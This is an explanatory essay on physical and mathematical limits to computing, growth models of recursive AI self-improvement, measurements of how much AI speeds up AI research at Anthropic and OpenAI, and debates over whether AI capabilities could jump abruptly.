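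The formula assumes that one operation takes one complete change of state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum system for which this is false. Its state is a broad wave spread over many steps of the calculation, so the system can carry out any number of steps while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. In this design, the number of steps per second per unit of energy has no upper limit. But its clock needs about one quantum bit per step, so a long calculation takes up a lot of space. Jordan concludes that a limit on speed also requires limits on how densely information can be packed and how fast signals can travel.

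Bekenstein's bound is a limit on packing. It says that a system of total energy *E* inside a sphere of radius *R* can hold at most

2π*ER*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits,

where *c* is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the answer is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's hot plasma would hold only about 2 × 10³¹, and a Rubin processor has about 2 × 10¹² bits of fast memory. Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, explains that the bound applies to complete, isolated systems with weak gravity, and that most supposed counterexamples leave out some of the energy, such as the mass of the container. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, found that it doesn't limit every kind of quantum information unless the sender and the receiver both face restrictions on space and energy. With present memories thirty orders of magnitude below the bound, these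 exceptions hardly matter for AI.

The speed of light already constrains computers, because a signal needs at least *d*/*c* seconds to travel a distance *d*. At the 1.83 gigahertz of NVIDIA's earlier H100 chip, light covers 16 centimetres per clock cycle, as Ho and colleagues point out. Crossing a 300-metre data centre takes a microsecond, or about 1,800 cycles, so the parts of a large machine must do a lot of computation on their own between messages. Signals in brains are much slower. Even the fastest nerve fibres carry them at only about 100 metres per second, which means they take a millisecond to cover ten centimetres. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer the size of a small country could coordinate its parts as quickly as a brain does.

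In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the website of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the physicist Roberts calculates that about 10³⁷ GPUs, the processors used for AI, would collapse into a black hole if gathered in one place. They would weigh as much as 150 million Suns. The real limit is probably lower, because the calculation assumes that the pile keeps its density as it grows, whereas cold matter collapses under its own weight at around three solar masses. Roberts expects money to run out long before then. The essay argues that physical limits matter mainly to people who imagine AI as an all-powerful god, and that anyone who thinks of it as a very important technology can ignore them. This seems right, since everything that people hope or fear from AI in the coming decades would need far fewer GPUs.

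### Limits set by mathematics

Some problems have no general solution, however much computing power is available. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a test existed, someone could write a program that runs the test on itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts, so the test would be wrong about that program. An AI system therefore can't have a method that settles every question about how an arbitrary successor will behave. It could still prove a great deal about a successor designed to be easy to check.

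Other problems are solvable but take too long. Mathematicians have proved that the time needed to find the winner of a chess position on an *n*-by-*n* board grows exponentially with *n*. For many practical puzzles, such as scheduling, nobody has found a fast method that always works or proved that there is none. Trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices takes 2^*n* steps. In one year, the 100-megawatt data centre could try every combination of about 94 choices, at one operation per combination. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, nearly 10³⁰ times as fast, could manage 193, only about twice as many. Intelligence helps more than speed here, because real problems usually have structure that makes most combinations irrelevant.

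Chaos limits prediction in a similar way, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, and a millionfold improvement extends it by 40. The gains would be smaller in the real atmosphere, where errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. But an AI system could often achieve its aims without long forecasts by correcting its course as it went, as a driver does when gusts of wind push the car.

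For a few tasks, mathematicians have proved how good the best method can be. Sorting *n* items by comparing pairs takes at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case, because each comparison has two outcomes and the method must distinguish *n*! possible orders. For a million items, the minimum is about 18.5 million. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, needs at most 19 million, so no intelligence could reduce the number by more than about 3%. If OpenAI's lower bound holds, the exponent of matrix multiplication cannot be lowered any further either. No comparable theorem limits how well a machine could do research, write software or persuade people.

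### Ceilings and speed limits

In the growth models of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, machine capability rises along a curve that flattens out at a ceiling, and the shortest possible round of self-improvement limits how steeply the curve can climb. Raising the ceiling increases how capable machines can eventually become, but it doesn't speed up the climb. Even if physical limits allow a billionfold improvement, a company that is waiting for a grid connection will not progress any sooner.

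Power supply is one limit on how fast AI computing can expand. In 2025 Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, so a hundredfold expansion would take 10–30% of it. Building more power stations takes time. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites a design by Damon Binder for a simple solar power system that abundant robot labour could double in weeks. If each doubling took four weeks, a hundredfold expansion would take about six months. This assumes a large robot workforce, which somebody would have to build first.

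All the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. If the cooling water warms by ten degrees, a 100-megawatt site has to pump about 2.4 tonnes of it every second. New chips also arrive slowly, because a wafer of advanced chips takes months to make and a new factory takes years to build. A clinical trial that follows patients for a year cannot finish sooner, though a better designer might need fewer trials. Epoch AI says people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how difficult each technology would be to develop. It suggests choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating the time and resources required.

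### What the headroom implies

Forethought adds up the headroom in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. It allows about six for more efficient chips, five for making more chips with energy available on Earth, another nine for capturing all the Sun's output, and twelve for better software. The software figure is the least certain. Forethought starts from a hypothetical model that trains with 10²⁹ operations, five orders of magnitude more than the estimate for a human brain over a lifetime. It then adds four to ten more, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. Any error in the estimate for the brain changes the total by the same factor. Software improvement must have a ceiling, because a computer with a fixed memory can run only finitely many programs and one of them must be the best at any given task, but nobody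 knows how good that program would be.

A trillionfold gain from software would let a machine do what used to take a trillion times as much computation. That would not make it a trillion times as intelligent, and how much more intelligent it became would depend on the task and the scale. A small increase can also have a large effect. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet humans have achieved far more.

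Headroom also doesn't determine whether progress will be gradual or sudden. Landauer's limit allows engineers to close the five-million-fold gap in 22 doublings or in a single step. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, but his calculation didn't show when that would happen. Epoch AI notes that no rocket got there for another 41 years.

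Hardware and software advances also face different speed limits. Factories have to make more efficient chips, and larger data centres need power and cooling, so a sudden advance in chip design would take months or years to have its full effect. Better software can run on chips that are already installed, so electricity and factories will do little to slow a jump that comes from software, although developers may still have to train and test a new model.

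## Self-improvement and the time each round takes

AI research consists largely of reading, reasoning, writing code and running experiments, and AI systems already do part of this work. If a system's research produces a better system, which then does the research better, progress could speed up without new chips. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good described it in 1965 and predicted it would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

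A round of self-improvement begins when the current system, usually working with people, suggests changes to the training data, the network's design or the training method. It writes the code for experiments and runs them on the available chips. The developer then trains a new model with the changes that worked, tests it, and uses it in the next round. The new model makes that round more effective only if it is better at AI research, so an improvement only in chess, for example, would not help.

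### The basic equation

The simplest model of the loop is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*,

where *A* is some measure of the system's ability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how strongly progress depends on the ability already reached, because doubling *A* multiplies the speed of progress by 2^*r*. If *r* is 0, ability grows in a straight line. Between 0 and 1 it grows faster than that but more slowly than any exponential. At exactly 1 it grows exponentially, and above 1 it reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth.

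The table shows the value of *A* in four cases that all start at 1 and initially grow by 50% a year.

| *r* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 16 | 1,600 |

With *r* at 1.5, the first doubling takes 14 months and each later one takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But after one year, *A* is only 8% higher than in the exponential case. Few measures of AI ability are precise enough to detect that difference.

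The equation can be useful even if progress never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the philosopher Toby Ord published in August 2026, treats the date when the curve reaches infinity as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then. Until that happens, the curve could still describe progress across a wide range of abilities.

### How returns to research determine *r*

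Economists have a standard model of research, due to Charles Jones, that recent work on AI has adapted:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*).

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is its productivity. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and it falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* is positive if ideas become harder to find, as they usually do once researchers have used up the easy ones.

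In most industries *L* is a number of people, and better products do not create more of them. AI is different. If *A* measures how efficiently AI software uses chips, doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With a fixed amount of computing power *C*, research labour is *L* = *CA*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*).

So *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, which exceeds 1 exactly when *λ* is larger than *β*. Suppose *λ* is 0.6, so that doubling the workforce raises its output by about half. If *β* is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency slows further percentage gains by about a quarter for a workforce of the same size, and *r* is 1.2. If *β* is 0.8, *r* is 0.8, and growth is slower than exponential even though AI does all the research.

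The two exponents are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate, the model implies that the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *L* equals *λ*/*β*. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares these two rates using evidence about software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, with the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort. It finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts the ratio above 1. In that case, the first AI systems able to do all of AI development could produce far better ones within months, without extra computing power.

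Ord points out that the adapted model describes an explosion in efficiency or labour, not growth in intelligence itself. That makes it a kind of lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter. But a million copies of a mediocre researcher might all miss the same idea, so it would be a mistake to treat efficiency as a substitute for every kind of ability.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

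The power *A*^*r* is a convenient choice, and some of the model's behaviour comes from that choice. With a power, all growth faster than exponential ends in infinity. Ord shows that this isn't true in general. His simplest example is

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*.

If ability *A* starts at 2, the *n*th doubling takes roughly 1/*n* as long as the first. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long. Ability therefore stays finite at every date, although it eventually outgrows every exponential curve.

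If d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*) and *f* stays positive, the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) from the starting level to infinity is the total time needed for all the small gains. Growth is singular when that total is finite. In these smooth equations, the gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow. Raising the logarithm in Ord's example to the power 1.01 is enough to make growth singular again. The gap becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round takes.

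### Generation time

Real self-improvement loops move in steps, because a half-trained model does no research. In a differential equation, by contrast, every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next one. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It varies greatly with the kind of improvement. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, while a better method of training the model takes months. A successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

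Suppose no round can take less than a week. Then only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability can't reach infinity no matter how much each round adds. Ord's theorem states exactly when it can. If *Tₙ* is the length of the *n*th round, growth is singular if and only if

1. the total *T₁* + *T₂* + *T₃* + … is finite, and
2. ability eventually passes every fixed level as the rounds continue.

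Both conditions are necessary, and doing far more than one of them requires cannot compensate for failing the other.

Ray Solomonoff's example from 1985 meets both. Suppose AI takes over the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 years, so in this model computer speed doubles infinitely many times within four years. Hans Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't grow exponentially. It is finite if computers of the *n*th generation are *n*² times as fast as the first, but not if they are only *n* times as fast.

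Real generation times can't shrink to nothing, so Ord thinks singular growth is much harder to achieve than the smooth equations suggest. But this is less reassuring than it sounds. Consider two loops that start at *A* = 1 with a first round of one year:

- **Loop one.** Round *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. By Ord's theorem its growth is not singular, but after four rounds, or just over two years, *A* is a number with 620 digits.
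- **Loop two.** Round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. Its growth is singular, but *A* has barely reached 10 after nearly nine years, and infinity is about a century away.

The theorem is about what happens in the limit. For practical purposes, the speed of the next few rounds matters far more.

### The shape of an explosion

Ord considers it quite plausible that each round will improve ability by a roughly constant percentage while the generation time falls to some minimum. This gives four phases:

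1. People do nearly all the research, and ability grows exponentially at the pace they can manage.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises. Only in this phase is growth faster than exponential.
3. AI does all the research, but the rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

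Solomonoff's example shows how fast the third phase could be if no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings take almost four years, and after that computers double in speed every month, which is a factor of 4,096 a year. Even if AI only made everything in AI research happen ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

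The second phase is also where an explosion would be hardest to recognise from the data. Suppose a measure of AI ability rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the measure will grow about 310-fold in a year, but Ord shows that it will never reach infinity. Whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the whole future course of the loop, and strong returns later can offset weak returns in one stretch. Measurements over a limited period therefore cannot confirm or rule out an explosion unless one assumes a particular equation. Ord still counts an *r* above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, and an *r* below 1 as evidence against it.

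A growth model can fit past data well and still mislead about the future. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a 1960 model of hyperbolic growth in which the human population became infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

None of these curves has a break, but a company's customers may still see one because they see only the models it releases. Suppose a company's best internal model follows the curve with *r* = 1.5 in the table above, and the company releases its best model at the start and after 1, 2, 3 and 3.9 years. The public sees ability go from 1 to 1.8, then 4, 16 and 1,600. By the method AI Impacts uses, with an exponential trend through the first four releases, the last release is a discontinuity of only about four years of progress at the earlier rate,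 even though ability rises a hundredfold in 11 months. Inside the company, every intermediate version existed, if only for a moment. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that recursive self-improvement does not start at a single moment.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

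The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies, which could explain the gap.

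Faster AI progress doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development, because a single new method could also cause it. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

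METR also thinks other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Taken literally, 80% of the extra 0.9 means that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. It is hard to know how much to trust this figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

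The assessment also shows how different progress can look to people outside an AI company than to those inside it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that with public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That reading no longer works once the chart includes unreleased models. Ryan Greenblatt, whose earlier estimates found fast but continuous progress, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

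### The companies' own figures

Anthropic stated in a public document in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the document was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly due to AI, as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed this threshold.

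Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. The first measure tracks how close AI is to improving itself without people, but it doesn't show how much faster each round of improvement becomes, since the tasks AI takes over may not be the ones that were slowing research down.

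OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company's AI agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such numbers, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

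OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up in November, examined where the agents are weak. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Success therefore varied widely by kind of work, and the weakest kind may determine the overall pace of research.

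Researchers' impressions of their own productivity are weaker evidence still. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI. In a later round, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR believes the true gain could be much larger, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that benefit most. When METR surveyed technical workers in 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor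 at judging such effects.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked backwards from the doubling to the help researchers must be getting. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. For example, if each used to contribute half, algorithms must now contribute three times as much. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 to allow for uncertainty.
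2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, output rises with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore have increased by a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the present figure must be higher still, perhaps 10.

Anthropic employees informally estimate that internal models multiply their work by about 12, which fits the calculation surprisingly well. Cotra expects better models to speed researchers up further, and thinks the effect could compound very quickly. But the same calculation supports the sceptics, because it implies that ten times the labour only doubles progress. The calculation is simple, and its second step depends heavily on labour and experiments being equally important.

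The doubling doesn't reveal the value of *r* either. In the basic equation, the percentage growth rate is *kA*^(*r*−1). For that rate to double, ability has to rise fourfold if *r* is 1.5 and 32-fold if *r* is 1.2. But the rate could also double with *r* at 1 or below if AI has taken over a larger share of the work, as in Ord's second phase. The acceleration would then end when there was nothing left to automate.

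### Diminishing returns

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion assume extraordinary growth without extraordinary evidence. Their prediction requires fast growth to continue until machines are hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, but fast growth usually slows down before then. He compares research to fishing, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded over forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research into computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen.

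The equations already account for ideas getting harder to find, through *β*, so the question is whether the feedback is stronger than this effect. The drug figures can't answer it, because new drugs do not carry out drug research. The figures for chips are more relevant, and they support the view that the feedback is stronger. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, so it grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years, while the research effort needed to sustain this pace grew only eighteenfold. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. If the chips had been doing the research, and nothing else had slowed progress, the ratio would have been far above the threshold of 1.

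Chip research also needs laboratories and factories, and better chips do not create more of them. Thorstad's point about duration is stronger than his point about ideas, because a ratio above 1 today may not stay above 1 while ability grows a thousandfold. METR's data cover only about a year of faster progress.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects it to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. If this means that each unit of progress now produces another 0.1 to 0.2 units in the next round, the formula for a nuclear pile below its critical threshold applies, and all later rounds together would add only 11–25% to the original gain.

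This is hard to reconcile with Eth and Davidson, who think full automation would probably put the loop above the threshold. Much depends on what counts as research effort, since they count researchers, while Naam stresses that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. If growing budgets for computing power caused much of the past progress, comparing that progress with the number of researchers alone makes research look more productive than it was. Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's results, published six weeks later, do show acceleration, but the rate has doubled only once, which is not yet runaway acceleration. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could prove him wrong.

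### Experiments, training runs and people

The most serious objection is probably that computing power for experiments would run short. A million AI researchers with good ideas would still need chips to test them. In Cotra's model, where labour and experiments matter equally, a fixed supply of chips halves the strength of the feedback, and *r* becomes 1 + *λ*/2 − *β*. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, *r* falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and no explosion occurs.

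Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that compute fell in proportion to every gain in efficiency, the same chips could run more experiments, and *r* would return to 1.2. The reply works well for small experiments, but less well if a method has to be tested on the largest models, because each test uses a large share of the chips however efficient the software is. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell how METR dealt with this problem.

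Training time also limits the loop. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that training each new generation could take months, but note that past algorithmic progress has also made training more efficient. A developer could use a tenfold gain to shorten a 90-day run to nine days, or to give a 90-day run ten times the effective computing power, but can't get the full benefit of both. If companies prefer the better model, rounds will stay long and outsiders will see fewer but bigger jumps.

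The last objection is that people will keep doing some of the work. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what happens when coding speeds up but a strict bottleneck remains elsewhere. By Kwa's reasoning, if researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding ten times as fast, their output rises by a factor of only 1.8. Even instant coding would at most double it.

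This limit holds only while people do the other half of the work, and companies are trying to automate that half too. Judging which experiments to run may be much harder to automate than coding, or may just be automated later. Some human work could also remain because people insist on it. If a company requires a two-week human review before each new model joins the research, it can complete at most 26 rounds a year, however capable its models become. The review would rule out singular growth, but it wouldn't limit how much each round adds, and a competitor that skipped it could go faster.

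## New methods, idle computing power and abilities that appear abruptly

Machine intelligence could also jump without a self-improvement loop. Someone might find a method far better than current ones, and it might immediately run on a large number of existing chips. Or a larger model built with current methods might have an ability that every smaller model lacked.

### The argument that intelligence is simple

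If a technology rests on one idea, researchers will probably discover it in one step, and that step will be large if the technology is valuable. AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument and lists three reasons why intelligence might be simple. Intelligence evolved fairly quickly. Other intellectual work may mostly require the same kinds of thinking as Go. And deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, may already be the algorithm and need only more hardware and some adjustment.

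The last reason gives little support for expecting a jump, because if researchers already have the main idea, discovering it can't cause a future jump. AI Impacts considers the whole argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. The group would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, and if simple inventions caused jumps more often than its own searches suggest.

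### From apes to humans

The main evidence for a missing idea is our own species. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, a short time for evolution, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. In the 2021 discussions with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, so a small change to a chimpanzee-like design must have opened up a huge range of new activities. Selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people happened to produce a brain that could also learn metallurgy and nuclear physics, which nothing in our past had selected for. Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but have had nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world.

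Christiano replied that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not scientific ability, and that early humans were not so far ahead of other apes on those measures. Leaps are less surprising in traits that nobody is optimising. AI developers are optimising for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to rise much more steadily. AI Impacts similarly concludes that if someone had bred animals for the things humans are good at, there would probably have been creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains and human-like but somewhat weaker abilities.

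Yudkowsky objected that this explains only why AI might follow a different curve from evolution, and doesn't show that the curve will be smooth. That seems right, since Christiano's reply removes much of the evidence for a jump but adds little evidence against one. Simple changes that made apes better at accumulating culture almost certainly existed, since humans evolved. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* suggests a better question, which is whether people building AI would overlook changes like these for long. Thousands of researchers who try variations and measure the results are less likely than evolution to miss a large, easy gain. But they can still miss one, as most computer vision specialists did by neglecting neural networks until 2012.

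Fossils also suggest a gradual process. Three million years ago our ancestors had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres, little larger than a chimpanzee's. A million years ago the figure was around 900, and today it is about 1,350. Shulman sees no strong evidence in this history for a fundamental change in the brain's "software", rather than more hardware and slowly increasing selection for thought, communication and culture. Skulls can't show whether such a change happened, though, because a change in wiring would leave hardly any trace in them.

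Culture explains much of the rest. Human brains reached roughly their present size at least 200,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. People with much the same brains therefore made almost all the progress from stone tools to spacecraft, because they could build on what earlier generations had learned. There is still a threshold, but in a different place, since at some point each generation must have begun to add more knowledge than it lost. Culture also leaves unexplained why the species that accumulates it is the one whose individuals reason best about unfamiliar problems, and why a few scientists and inventors have contributed far more than their share.

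It isn't clear that AI has an equivalent threshold ahead of it. Most of what an animal learns dies with it because genes can't pass it on, and culture got round this bottleneck. Language models never faced it in the same form, since they start by training on an enormous amount of human writing. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* criticises a related argument, that training will create an inner learner that learns much faster than the training process does, as evolution created human minds. AI may have other bottlenecks. If millions of copies of a model could permanently pool what each had learned on the job, that might resemble the beginning of culture.

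*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, written to criticise Christiano's reply, describes the arguments on this subject as speculative and reports only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff. The human case justifies a shift of about that size. It happened once, while evolution was selecting for something else, and it is much stronger evidence that a large leap is possible than that one has any particular probability.

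### New methods in AI's own record

One of AI's breakthroughs came in the yearly ImageNet contest, in which programs had five guesses to name the object in a photograph. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet cut it to 15.3%. At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, that 10.5-point gain would have taken a little over four years. It took one, which makes a discontinuity of about three and a half years, though this estimate is weak because it rests on only two earlier results. AlexNet's main ideas dated from the 1980s, but there was now more labelled data and graphics chips were faster. AlexNet mattered mostly because it began a steep run of further improvements, which brought the winner's error rate down to 3.6% by 2015.

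AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, broke its trend more clearly. In tests on a single computer, it won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. That record corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 rating points, although some opponents were weak. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best human players. Yudkowsky points out that nearly all of AlphaGo's ingredients were old, so a system can have most of its successor's parts and still lack most of its successor's ability. Gradualists can answer that few people had worked on Go programs with anything like Google's resources. AI Impacts raises the same issue about AlphaZero, a later program that learned several board games with one method. A jump in this ability means less if hardly anybody had been trying to build one system that plays many games.

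Long reasoning, which developers introduced in late 2024, is a better test because companies were by then spending billions of dollars on language models. Each puzzle in Chollet's ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that OpenAI's ordinary language models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize called this a "step-function increase" and argued that no amount of extra computing power would have brought GPT-4 to the same level.

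At 1.25 points a year, the rise from 5% to 75.7% is a discontinuity of about 56 years, but that figure depends on which systems are included in the trend. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives 32% for o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and 53% for a method by the researcher Jeremy Berman that combined a language model with evolutionary search. ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of cheap contest entries could reach 81% on another hidden set of puzzles. o3 was far ahead of every earlier language model but only a modest advance on everything people had tried on the puzzles. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles.

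OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2% of the problems on FrontierMath when other models solved less than 2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*. OpenAI ran that test itself, and may have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems than Epoch AI did in its own tests, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Whatever the exact score, o3's method of computing for longer before answering clearly worked. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that this method had brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. It produced leaps on tests where earlier models had scored almost nothing, but on a broader measure, METR's time horizon, it only produced faster growth in 2025, without a large break.

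Newer versions of these tests have since gone the same way:

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24%, best contest entry of 2025 | 91%, best contest entry of 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43%, GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 25%, o3, December 2024 | 87%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | under 10%, Claude Opus 4.5, early 2026 | 88%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |

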